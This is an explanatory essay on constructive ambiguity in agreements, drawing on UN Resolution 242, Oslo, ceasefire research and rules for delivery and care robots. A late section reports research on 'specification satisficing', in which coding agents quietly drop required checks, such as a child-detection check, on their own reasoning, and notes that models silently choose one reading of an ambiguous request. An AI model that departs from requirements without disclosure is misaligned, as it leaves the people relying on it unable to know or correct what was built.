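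People also saw the same contest with the vague candidate replaced by one who stood exactly in the middle of the vague range, which isolated the effect of vagueness. Without party labels, vagueness gained 39 votes and lost 35 across 482 comparisons, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. With party labels, the net gain was 2.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 4).

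Most of that second gain came from the candidate's own party. In 114 comparisons, the candidate who became vague belonged to the respondent's party. Seven of the 14 people who had preferred the opponent switched to their own party's candidate, and only one of the other 100 switched away, for a net gain of 5.3 points. Among members of the opposing party, the vague candidate gained four votes and lost four. These numbers are small, but another survey question suggests a reason. People guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood about a third of a step closer to them than the middle of the range. They did not do this for candidates without a party label.

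The last finding is a little surprising, because in Marti and colleagues' experiment people greatly overestimated how many others shared their judgments. Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents gave the benefit of the doubt to vague politicians from their own party, but did not assume that every vague politician agreed with them. When no parties were shown and the exact candidate's position was in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32 per cent chose the vague candidate.

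The advantage may also be hard to reproduce with a real politician. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 presidential election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination. It hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and it made her less popular relative to Donald Trump.

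### What discussion does to a disagreement

If a vague sentence wins few extra supporters, the tenants have less to lose by discussing what it means, though they might still worry that discussion will drive them further apart. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, both before and after the weekend.

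The researchers asked whether discussion helps people see their options on a common scale. Suppose the parent ranks three injury limits in the order strict, medium, loose, and the manager ranks them medium, loose, strict. The tenant with the bad hip puts the loose limit first, the strict one second because the owner would subsidise it, and the medium one last. Two of the three prefer strict to medium, two prefer medium to loose, and two prefer loose to strict. Whichever limit they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one.

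The parent and the manager each have a favourite limit and like other limits less the further those are from it. Economists call such rankings single-peaked. The third ranking dips in the middle, and the cycle could not occur without that dip. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same scale, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option in a majority vote. Anyone who accepts her top few options then accepts an unbroken range of limits, so the tenants could look for a common limit by comparing two people at a time.

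List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one scale, which is two-thirds in the example. Across the 13 issues, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after discussion, but agreement on the best option fell slightly. On whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, the share rose from 52 to 80 per cent, while people remained about as divided over the best policy as before. In one poll for a Texas electricity company, discussion reduced an apparent consensus. At the start, 112 of the 156 people who gave a first choice (72 per cent) favoured the same way of meeting demand, but after the weekend only 79 of 225 (35 per cent) did.

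The improvement was 15 points among the people who knew most about the issue at the end and 5 points among the rest. It was also largest on issues that had received little public attention. The three most familiar issues, including the future of the British monarchy, showed no gain on average, and the share fell by about 11 points among the less informed participants. This gives the tenants another reason to discuss the lobby while the robot is still new.

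Discussion can bring people closer together if they are trying to write something they can all accept. The moderators of the deliberative polls did not steer people towards or away from consensus, whereas the Habermas Machine was used to find common ground. In that larger experiment, with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people often changed their views and moved towards a shared position. Participants also preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and more informative. Groups that used the machine became less divided, but groups whose members only shared their opinions did not.

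The two parts of a DELTA score may also need different treatment. Dong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who separated an individual's uncertainty about a case from disagreement between individuals. Giving people more context reduced the uncertainty, and deliberation reduced the disagreement. Using the same remedy for both tended to improve one while worsening the other. In the apartment building, the two tenants who couldn't say whether the rule covered the lobby may need only to learn how fast the robot moves, while the five who would allow the trip and the three who would forbid it need to talk to each other.

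### Signing an agreement and rating a proposal

Survey respondents can agree strongly or slightly, but a government either signs a treaty or doesn't, and a reluctant signature counts as much as an eager one. A vague text that turned strong agreement into slight agreement would look worse in the Habermas Machine data but would not lose a negotiator any signatures. This removes one objection to vagueness but doesn't provide a reason for it. To gain signatures, a drafter has to win over people who would otherwise refuse, and the share of people who disagreed in the data hardly changed.

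Negotiators have a better chance of winning wider support with vague wording than people who write statements on Pol.is. Negotiators lose something if they fail to agree, as did the players who failed to meet in New York, while someone who votes against a statement on Pol.is loses nothing. A government that would reject a clause on its merits may accept it to stop a war. Negotiators can also word a vague phrase to address the objections raised, as they did with the ceasefire clause of 1973. A statement on a public website is more likely to be vague because its writer hadn't thought about the details, and it may offer neither side anything in particular.

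Trust in whoever will interpret the vague wording also matters. Party supporters were generous to a vague candidate from their own party, and a government may sign a vague clause because it expects to help interpret it. Someone rating a stranger's proposal has no such assurance. Dong and colleagues suggest that vague statements may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

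This explanation fits the results, but none of the researchers tested it directly by giving negotiators a vague text in some talks and a precise one in others. The diplomatic examples are also a biased sample, because people remember ambiguous texts that both sides signed more readily than those that somebody refused. Even if vague wording wins more signatures, they may be worth less if the agreement later fails.

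Referendums combine features of both settings. Voters can only say yes or no to wording they didn't negotiate, and they may have little influence over what follows. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, the wording left real doubt about what a "Yes" would authorise, and "Yes" lost by about one percentage point. Nobody knows whether a clearer question would have gained or lost "Yes" votes. Canada later passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge before a vote whether the proposed referendum question is clear enough.

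The tenants' meeting is a small referendum, and the parent's vote should depend on how much she trusts the engineer who will set the robot's speed. If she sees the engineer as voters see a candidate from their own party, she will expect a strict reading of the wording and vote yes. If the manager is hiring the engineer, she may want to know the speed before she votes.

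## Whether deliberately vague agreements hold when applied

Signatures won by vague wording are worth less if the agreement breaks down when somebody tries to carry it out. Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 November 1967, is one of the best-documented tests, because the delegates explained in public what they thought they were voting for. In six days that June, Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. Council members wanted Israel to withdraw and its neighbours to make peace, but they disagreed about how far Israel had to withdraw.

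### Five drafts and a missing word

Clear demands for a full withdrawal had already failed that summer. In the UN General Assembly, a Soviet draft fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Its preamble lost by 57 votes to 36, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Six-Day War* (1967). A Latin American draft that asked Israel to leave "all the territories" also failed to win a two-thirds majority.

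By late November the Council had five drafts. The one in the UN Security Council's *India, Mali, Nigeria* (1967) kept the word "all". An American draft, which JTA's *Security Council Gets 2 Draft Resolutions on Mideast Crisis* printed in full, did not. Britain and the Soviet Union submitted their own, and the Soviet Union later added a second. Four of the five show the range of wording:

| Draft | Wording on withdrawal | Result |
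|---|---|---|
| India, Mali and Nigeria, 7 November | "from all the territories occupied" | Not put to a vote |
| United States, 7 November | "from occupied territories" | Not put to a vote |
| Britain, 16 November | "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" | Adopted, 15 to 0 |
| Soviet Union, 20 November | "to the positions they held before 5 June 1967" | Not put to a vote |

According to the US State Department's official history of the war, Israel would not cooperate with a peace effort based on the word "all", arguing that such an explicit demand would decide the outcome of the talks in advance. The United States also opposed the word, arguing that a resolution could not work if one party rejected it from the start. Israel disliked the British draft but acquiesced because it expected the alternative to be worse, and the Arab governments were no more enthusiastic about the draft.

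The British ambassador, Lord Caradon, defended his draft two days before the vote. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, 1381st Meeting* (1967) shows that both sides had pressed him to change the clause on withdrawal and that he had refused. He called the wording "perfectly plain", but he also warned against "over-definition in advance". He said the Council should first state some principles and send a special representative to the region, who would work out with the governments how to apply them. If the members tried to write detailed instructions, he said, they might never agree.

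Nobody could safely amend such a text, even to add something popular. The American and Soviet drafts had both called for limits on the arms race in the Middle East, and Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, regretted that the British draft did not. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the Council that he would have proposed adding them but feared that any amendment would upset the balance, so the resolution left them out.

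### What the members said they had voted for

Members stated their readings of the draft publicly. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, 1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that India told the others just before the vote that it understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", repeating "all" for emphasis. India added that this did not rule out border changes by mutual agreement. After the vote, the Soviet Union announced that it had supported the draft as India interpreted it. Bulgaria, Mali and Nigeria also said "all". France pointed to the French text, which it thought left no room for doubt.

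Eban replied that negotiators had discussed and deliberately left out the words India was reading into the text. Goldberg said he had voted for the draft "and not for each and every speech", though he conceded that he had also voted for his own. Argentina's ambassador said that the withdrawal clause did not express a complete idea and that he would have preferred a clearer one, but he had voted for it because the parties were likely to cooperate with the special representative.

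The countries that had fought the war had no vote on the Council. Egypt and Jordan told the Council that complete Israeli withdrawal had to be the first step. Syria rejected the resolution as a vague call with no time limit. Eban did not accept it that day and said he would send his government only the English version. Israel announced its acceptance the following May.

The tenants did not know that they read "undue" differently, but it was clear to anyone at the Council's meeting that the members disagreed about the clause. They all voted for it anyway because they agreed on a specific action, which was for the UN to send a representative to the region quickly.

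### Arguments from grammar

Supporters of a partial withdrawal rely on the missing "the". In English, a plural noun without "the" or "all" may refer to only some of the things it names. If a landlord reports the removal of asbestos from flats on the third floor, some flats there may still have it. The drafting history supports this reading, since the Council received drafts containing "all" but adopted one without it.

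But omitting "the" doesn't always imply "some". A sign that reads "Keep prams out of stairwells" applies to every stairwell. The resolution's clause also omits "all" and "the" when it calls for the withdrawal of "Israel armed forces", and Israel could hardly have complied by withdrawing only half its soldiers from each place.

The French version of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242 (1967)* refers to withdrawal "des territoires occupés". Here "des" is a contraction of "de les", meaning "from the", whereas "from some occupied territories" would normally be "de territoires occupés". France's ambassador argued that this settled the matter, because the French text was as authentic as the English. But French often requires an article where English has none, so a translator might have written "des" without intending to add anything. The negotiators had also bargained over the English words.

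The preamble emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", which counts strongly against any claim that Israel could keep land simply because it had won the war. It doesn't exclude border changes that both sides freely accept, which India and Brazil both allowed for. The next clause, on the right of every state to live within "secure and recognized boundaries", also suggests that the parties had yet to agree on some boundaries. The Soviet Union answered that this clause could not serve as a pretext for keeping soldiers on Arab land.

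Adding "the" before "territories" in Resolution 242 would have settled less than the long argument about it suggests. Even if Israel had conceded that "territories" meant all of them, it could have insisted on staying until each neighbour signed a treaty, while the neighbours insisted that it leave first. The parties would still disagree about whether and when Israel should have returned the Golan Heights, even if the question avoided the contested word. Their dispute was about what each side should do, so clearer wording could not have ended it.

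### What the resolution led to

The UN secretary-general appointed the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring as special representative the next day. His mission "stumbled immediately over varying interpretations" of the resolution, according to the US State Department's *Volume Summary* on the years after the war. By the end of 1968 he had achieved nothing. The two sides first disagreed about the order of events. The Arab governments thought the resolution already obliged Israel to withdraw and that a general peace could follow. Israel wanted direct negotiations and signed treaties before it withdrew. The resolution asks for "the application of both" principles, withdrawal and peace, without putting either first, so each side could insist that the other begin.

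Israel and Jordan also negotiated secretly that year. Israel offered to return political control of about two-thirds of the West Bank but keep its army there. King Hussein eventually broke off the talks. Neither government could blame the wording of Resolution 242, since they were discussing a particular map.

The resolution proved more useful later. The Council called for its implementation again in the ceasefire resolution that ended the war of October 1973, and Syria accepted it by accepting that ceasefire. Israel's peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, and its Oslo accords with the Palestinians in the 1990s, all referred to Resolution 242. The implied exchange of land for peace gave negotiators a starting point they didn't have to argue for again.

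Negotiators still had to make the exchange precise. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt and Israel signed two frameworks on the same day. One specified that Israel would leave the whole of Sinai in return for security arrangements, and it became a treaty within a year. The other dealt mainly with the Palestinians, and nobody carried it out. Brookings argues that the first framework would never have come about without a clear picture of the final settlement. So Caradon's plan to settle principles first and details later worked for Sinai, though agreeing on the details took more than a decade and followed another war.

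In the meantime, the vague clause favoured the side that held the land. Syria's ambassador warned of this on the day of the vote, reading out a newspaper report that Israelis had already founded four settlements in the occupied territories. The resolution had no deadline, so Israel could build more while diplomats debated what "territories" meant. Nabil Shaath, a Palestinian foreign minister, later complained that Israel had used the resolution to procrastinate. Delay would also hurt the parent in the apartment building if the robot kept crossing the lobby for years while the tenants discussed the word "undue".

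### What a precise text would have done in 1967

A resolution needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States opposed a text that required withdrawal from all the territories, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have vetoed one that let Israel keep some of them. Neither text was therefore in both governments' acceptance sets.

Washington and Moscow might have shared a third reading, which required full withdrawal except for small, mutually agreed border changes. India had described the British draft in much this way. Goldberg privately told King Hussein that Washington would support returning the West Bank to Jordan with minor border adjustments. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, later wrote that his government wanted the clause "left a little vague" so that negotiators could straighten out an awkward border, and that it had never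 contemplated giving Israel significant territory. The vague wording may therefore have hidden some agreement between Washington and Moscow as well as their disagreement.

Israel would probably have refused to cooperate even with a clearer resolution, because it wanted to keep the Golan Heights and was not prepared to return East Jerusalem. Caradon had told the Council that he wanted "a success on the ground", not merely a voting victory. Clearer wording might have given the Arab governments a better legal argument, but it would not have made any soldiers withdraw. Brazil's ambassador reported that the elected members wanted the resolution to fall under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, not enforcement.

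In July 1973, the United States vetoed a Security Council draft that deplored Israel's continuing occupation, although thirteen of the fifteen members supported it, JTA's *U.S. Vetoes Council Resolution* reported. A majority could not overcome a veto, and the realistic alternative to the British draft in 1967 was probably no resolution at all. It is hard to judge how much would have been lost without Resolution 242, because it is unclear how much credit it deserves for Israel's treaties with Egypt and Jordan. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had strong reasons of his own to want Sinai back and to move closer to the United States.

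### Oslo

People who think constructive ambiguity does harm cite the Oslo accords as their main example. Brookings argues that the ambiguity "prolonged—and ultimately doomed—the Oslo process". In this account, Israelis and Palestinians argued over the meaning of one provision after another, and so they delayed, renegotiated or never carried out agreements they had signed.

The interim agreement of 1995, for example, required Israel to withdraw its forces from more of the West Bank in three stages, ending at "specified military locations", but did not identify those locations. Palestinians expected to control most of the territory by the end. Israel's government under Benjamin Netanyahu maintained that Israel alone could decide the size of each stage. In 1997 it offered a first withdrawal, which the Palestinians rejected as far too small.

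A defender of Oslo can reply that the accords postponed the hardest questions openly, since the 1993 declaration listed Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders as subjects for later talks. Violence also badly damaged the process. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, and Palestinian suicide bombers killed many Israelis in the months that followed. When negotiators discussed specific terms for Jerusalem and the borders at Camp David in 2000, they failed to agree, so the parties evidently disagreed about much more than wording.

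This reply weakens the claim that ambiguity doomed Oslo, but not the claim that delay made the conflict harder to resolve. Brookings points out that Israeli settlements kept expanding for two decades, which reduced what a later agreement could offer the Palestinians. An open postponement would have had the same effect. Negotiators who leave a question for later, openly or through a vague clause, therefore need to consider what each side can do in the meantime. The Oslo negotiators could have paired the postponement with a settlement freeze, though Israel might have refused to sign.

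Greater precision wouldn't necessarily have helped the weaker side. When American mediators planned another framework in early 2014, they considered referring only to "Palestinian aspirations in Jerusalem" and letting each party sign with reservations. Brookings criticised this as hardly an agreement. But it expected a more detailed American proposal to come "at the expense of Palestinian interests", so it asked for an honest description of the minimum a two-state solution required.

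### Why failures of vague texts prove little

Negotiators tend to use vague wording when they can't agree on anything clearer, and such conflicts are more likely to resume whatever the wording. The many failed vague agreements that critics can list therefore don't show that vagueness caused the failures. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because some of the reasons for choosing the wording also affect the outcome.

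Suppose negotiators deal with 100 hard conflicts and 100 easy ones. Fighting resumes in 60 per cent of the hard ones and 20 per cent of the easy ones, and the wording makes no difference. If the negotiators write vague texts for 80 of the hard conflicts and 20 of the easy ones, the results look like this:

| | Hard conflicts | Easy conflicts | Fighting resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague text | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 |
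| Precise text | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

Vague agreements fail nearly twice as often here, although vagueness caused none of the failures. The two Camp David frameworks of 1978 show the same problem on a smaller scale. The same leaders signed both, so their personalities can't explain why the precise framework, on Sinai, succeeded and the vague one, on the West Bank, did not. But Sinai was a thinly populated desert that Israel was willing to exchange for peace with its strongest enemy, while the West Bank had a large population and holy places that both sides claimed. The precise framework may have succeeded because it dealt with the easier question, which was also easier to word precisely.

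The abstract of *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* predicts that people will want more specific constitutions when they are more divided and their political future is less certain. If the most divided countries do write the most detailed constitutions, a simple comparison will make detail look harmful. The paper also finds that common law countries have longer constitutions than civil law countries, but that the extra length doesn't always make them clearer, so page count is not a good measure of clarity.

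The record also leaves out agreements that nobody signed. If negotiators in the 80 hard conflicts in the table had insisted on precise wording, some would have reached no agreement, and the fighting might never have stopped. To find out whether vague wording was a mistake, we would need to compare its results with the outcomes the parties could realistically have had instead.

### Ceasefires that last and ceasefires that don't

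Researchers can reduce the selection problem by measuring how hard each conflict was and allowing for it. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) does this for the aftermath of wars, using hazard analysis to estimate the chance that fighting will resume at a given time if peace has lasted until then. Because sceptics had argued that strong agreements only reflect a peace that would have lasted anyway, Fortna controlled for factors including how decisive the victory was, how heavy the losses were and how powerful the two sides were.

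Peace still lasted longer after stronger agreements. The measures that made a difference included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers, and joint commissions to resolve disputes. This supports critics of vague wording only indirectly, since Fortna mainly compares strong agreements with weak ones. A demilitarized zone needs a definite line, so the parties must be precise about where their soldiers can go, but a joint commission gives them somewhere to argue about a clause they left unclear. Her controls also can't capture everything that made a war hard to end, such as how much each side cared about a holy city.

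Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, examined 50 ceasefires from civil wars between 1989 and 2008. Thirty-five of the 50 were made during the war. Earlier studies had concentrated on agreements from the last stage of a peace process, which leaves out those that never led to a settlement. Agreements with more provisions for flexibility, such as clauses that let the parties renegotiate terms or take up unresolved issues later, were more likely to be violated. Provisions for outside enforcement seemed to reduce violations, but that effect disappeared once Park accounted for flexibility.

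Park explains why flexibility may help trading partners but harm enemies in a civil war. A government that breaks a trade agreement this year can expect its partners to retaliate next year, and all of them want to keep trading. Rebels who have disarmed may not survive the first violation. If the terms might also change, each side has a reason to delay disarming, or to resume fighting to improve its position in the next talks.

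A flexible clause can be clear, as in "The parties will review the ceasefire line after six months." But vague clauses, like flexible ones, leave the parties unsure what they will finally have to do, so Park's explanation could apply to both. The selection problem partly remains, since enemies who trust each other least may be the ones who insist on being able to renegotiate. Some agreements fail for reasons that have little to do with their text. Sierra Leone's government signed a peace agreement with rebels in November 1996, and its own army, which had not accepted the terms, overthrew it six months later.

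### Following a clause to the dispute

Case studies can show how vague wording leads to a quarrel, but not how often. Itay Fischhendler's *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008) examines the water provisions of the 1994 treaty between Israel and Jordan. The two governments promised to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year for Jordan. They did not settle where it would come from, who would pay for it, or how the two countries would share a shortage. The vagueness made the treaty easier to defend at home, since neither government had to admit to a loss. When a severe drought struck in 1999, Israel proposed to cut its deliveries, and Jordan protested.

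The gap in the text did no visible harm while there was enough water, but it made a bad year worse. The governments still resolved the crisis and the treaty survived, so the case does not show that vague agreements collapse. Negotiating a drought formula in 1994 would have been harder than leaving it out, but perhaps easier than improvising one during a drought, when each side knew exactly how much water it stood to lose.

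Prediction markets offer many more cases. Of the ten flaws graded in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, three best predicted a dispute: a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or thing counts, and no named source to settle the answer. Resolution 242 has versions of all three. It doesn't define the extent of the withdrawal or identify the territories. It provides for a representative to promote agreement but gives him no authority to decide what the text means.

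The selection problem affects these grades too. Diplomats can't choose at random how clearly to write a peace treaty, but a market's operators could easily solve the problem by having an editor clarify a random half of their new rules, then comparing how often traders disputed each half.

### Clauses that governments could not water down

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram study something close to an experiment in international law to learn whether governments do what a flexible clause suggests or take advantage of the flexibility to do less. This is normally hard to tell, because governments save flexible wording for whatever they least want to do.

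Representatives of existing national human rights commissions drafted most of the Paris Principles, a set of standards for such commissions, at a workshop in 1991. Governments had almost no opportunity to soften the parts they disliked. The principles require some features and make others optional, including the power to hear individual complaints, which a commission "may" have. Since governments did not choose which features to make optional, Linos and Pegram could compare required and optional features with less risk that the optional ones were simply the most controversial.

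In a study of 22 safeguards in 107 national commissions, governments put more effort into the features that the Principles required firmly than into those that the Principles left flexible. Negotiators who soften a clause in the hope of achieving part of its purpose may therefore achieve less than that, if officials treat the clause as permission to concentrate on something else.

The drafters were not perfectly neutral and may have made a feature optional because they thought it less important. Human rights commissions also differ greatly from ceasefires, since a government that ignores an optional safeguard doesn't usually start a war. Still, this study deals with the selection problem more directly than the others here, and it gives the tenants a practical reason to be careful with their wording. If they write that the robot "must stop for children" and "should avoid undue risk", the manufacturer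 will probably spend its money on the sensor that detects children.

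## What changes when a machine applies the rule

Gunnar Jarring could spend all of 1968 discussing Resolution 242 with governments that read it differently, and none of them had to abandon its reading. A delivery robot that meets a child in the lobby has less than a second to brake or keep going. If its specification doesn't cover the child, the engineer's settings determine what it does.

Resolution 242 also had a default, because Israel held the land while diplomats argued about what "territories" meant. But everybody could see who held it, and Syria protested at once. Few tenants will ever see the robot's settings. The robot also applies its default dozens of times a day, and the same software may run in a thousand other buildings. Experience with treaties is therefore a better guide to rules that a machine applies rarely, slowly and in front of people who can object than to rules like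 the robot's.

Lawyers expect gaps like this. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, and conventions of interpretation limit how judges can read it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the usual methods of aligning AI with written rules have no equivalent of either remedy. The study tried both on rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution.

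### Choices that nobody announces

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, an example from *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026). The programmer may want one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or only the numbers that appear once (1, 3, 4). A human colleague would probably ask which, or work it out from the project. A typical model writes code for the first reading and doesn't mention the second. The code runs without errors, so a programmer who wanted the second may not notice the mistake for months.

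Some evidence on how much depends on asking comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, who built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The AI agent received an incomplete request, as a freelancer would, and could question a second language model that played the client and knew the full requirements. It then had to write the software without further help. Li and colleagues tested two models under three conditions:

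| Tasks passed out of 100 | No questions | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

So missing information accounts for most of the failures in the first column. Some of that information was probably trivial. The agent also had to find out how the client would start the program and what format the output should have, and a sensible program with the wrong format would fail. The agents also had instructions to ask, so the results don't show how often a model would ask without prompting. Even the best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67 tasks after asking questions.

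When the researchers tested the agent's understanding of requirements that the client had fully explained, it still gave a wrong answer, or none, for between 2.8 and 6.4 per cent of them, depending on the model.

A model can also depart from a requirement it has understood. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines "specification satisficing" as a pattern in which a coding agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but later commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent judges the second choice by its own premises, which may include conclusions that appear nowhere in the task. An agent programming the delivery robot might plan to check for children on every floor, then conclude that children never use the service corridor and leave out the check there. The robot would still stop for every child if the agent were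 right about the corridor. However clearly the tenants had written "must stop for children", they would still need to know that the agent had left out that check.

Human engineers fill gaps in rules too, and lawmakers sometimes invite them to. Dobbe and colleagues quote the European Commission's proposal for regulating AI, which let companies develop some technical solutions "at the discretion of the provider".

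### The cost of waiting

The tenants can put off the argument about "undue" or have it now. Either choice could have drawbacks, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

Let V be the benefit the robot would deliver before anything tests the agreement. Let p be the chance that a divisive case, one on which the tenants' readings give opposite verdicts, arises before they get a cheaper opportunity to settle the matter. If it does, they lose L. By waiting, they can expect V − pL. If they settle now, they pay C, the cost of arguing, and there is a chance q that the agreement collapses and they lose V as well. They can then expect (1 − q)V − C. Settling now is the better choice if

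pL > C + qV

With C = 5, q = 0.3 and V = 100, the right-hand side is 35. If L is also 100, the tenants should wait when p is 0.05, because the expected loss is 5, and settle when p is 0.63, because the expected loss is 63.

The robot can get from the first figure to the second just by making more trips. If one trip in 10,000 is divisive, and each trip is independent of the others, the chance of at least one divisive case in n trips is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

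| Trips before a cheaper chance to settle | Chance of a divisive case | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 5 | Wait |
| 4,300 | 35% | 35 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 63% | 63 | Settle |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100 | Settle |

At 40 trips a day, one robot needs about eight months to make 10,000 trips. If the manufacturer runs the same software in 1,000 buildings, its robots make that many in six hours. The other quantities would also change with the number of buildings, but the manufacturer can't count on having months to sort out the wording.

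Real trips are not independent. The children come home at half past three every school day, so a robot on duty then will meet the divisive case in its first week, and the tenants can see without a formula that they should discuss it. Other divisive cases may come in bunches, which makes the first one less likely to arrive soon. If they always come ten at a time, the chance of meeting any in 10,000 trips falls from 63 to about 10 per cent.

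The formula also counts the loss only once, which is reasonable if the first bad case leads to a meeting. But a silent default can cause the same loss repeatedly. In 100,000 trips the robot would encounter about ten divisive cases, and if nobody noticed, the tenants could lose 1,000 instead of 100.

The tenants may also learn from waiting. After some months of safe deliveries, people might be less inclined to walk out over a number. If q fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the right-hand side would fall from 35 to 15, so an argument that was too risky in January might be worth having in June. The tenants will learn much less if the robot keeps no record of its close calls.

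Adding up the losses doesn't show who bears them. The child in the lobby bears most of L, while the tenant with the bad hip loses most of V if the agreement collapses. Even if the total favours waiting, the parent can still fairly ask why her child should bear the risk so that others can avoid an awkward meeting.

The formula also treats a permanent injury the same as a loss that people can make good. The tenants could give the injury a much larger L. With L at 1,000, settling becomes worthwhile once p passes 3.5 per cent, after only about 360 trips, or nine days. They could also refuse to weigh a child's injury against convenience at all, in which case they shouldn't use this formula for the lobby.

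### From a stated purpose to a rule that a machine can check

If the tenants do decide to settle, someone has to translate their purposes into rules. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a five-stage process for this. Developers list what the machine can sense and do. They then work with users, lawyers, ethicists and others to write rules, check the rules for conflicts, build them into the machine, and verify that it complies.

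In the second stage, people replace each broad principle with something the machine can observe. For a care robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, the principle of autonomy became whether the person agrees to a call for help. The stakeholders' rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person did not agree, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

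The rule would stop the robot from calling for help when someone is lying unconscious on the floor, because a person who can't answer can't agree, though it seems respectful in other cases. A formal check compared the rules with the robot's purpose and found no permitted sequence of events in which it summoned help for an unresponsive person. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that a refusal counts only if the person is responsive. The robot then also had to be given a way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

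Another check found a conflict with the fire rule, which required the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute while the other rule forbids one until the fourth. As one way to resolve the conflict, Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute. Someone who strongly values autonomy might object that the robot now has to respect a refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The tenants would have to watch for repairs that remove a contradiction by quietly changing how much weight a value gets.

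People without technical training need help noticing such problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a program that lets lawyers and ethicists write rules like these and check them for conflicts. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, added a language model that explains each conflict in ordinary English, and used it in two case studies with non-technical stakeholders. The explanation is another translation, though, so a careful stakeholder would also ask for the sequence of events that produces the conflict.

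Another approach is to ask people about examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from one request and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. It then asks the user which result is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

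But TiCoder was designed for a single user, and the parent and the manager would give opposite answers about the lobby. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a formula as "sound" if it permits only behaviour that the user intends, and "complete" if it permits all of it. Software cannot check either property by itself, because only the user knows what they intended. A formula that keeps the robot out of the lobby after school could be sound and complete for the parent. For the manager it is sound but incomplete, because it rules out trips he wanted. Better translation will not produce one formula that is correct for both.

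Calinescu and colleagues accept that stakeholders may interpret a value so differently that they never reach a consensus. They would then cancel the project, and they consider this a positive outcome because it keeps a machine that could violate people's norms out of use. The tenant with the bad hip might disagree, and cancelling also relies on an interpretation of "undue", since it treats the risk from every possible robot as too high.

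### Leaving some questions open inside a specification

A specification must cover every case, but it can do so with an instruction such as "use the tenants' current setting" or "ask somebody". Engineers can therefore keep some of the openness that diplomats value.

The simplest way is to include an adjustable parameter. A verifier could prove that the robot stops in time at any top speed from 2 to 5 kilometres an hour, and the tenants could choose a speed in that range and change it later without a new proof. Calinescu and colleagues recommend making the rules themselves adjustable by putting them in guardrails, separate components that monitor the robot's decisions and restrict its actions. Developers can then revise a rule without fully retraining the robot. But the manufacturer chooses the initial setting, and so decides for any tenants who never change it.

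Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows several specifications at once. The robot could therefore also act alone only when the parent's, the manager's and the tenant's readings all permit it, and refer every other case to a person. Armesto and Kolb develop this idea into a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. In their example, an AI agent rebooking a business trip may hold a new domestic ticket in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks when the increase is close to that limit, and it must get approval for an international trip. The agent has to be more confident that an action is authorised when the action is more serious.

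The agent's instructions also list what nobody has decided yet. If the meeting time is missing, for example, the entry tells the agent to ask. This makes the gap visible, whereas an ordinary agent might guess the time and book the flight. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops such systems, propose the scheme but report no experiments.

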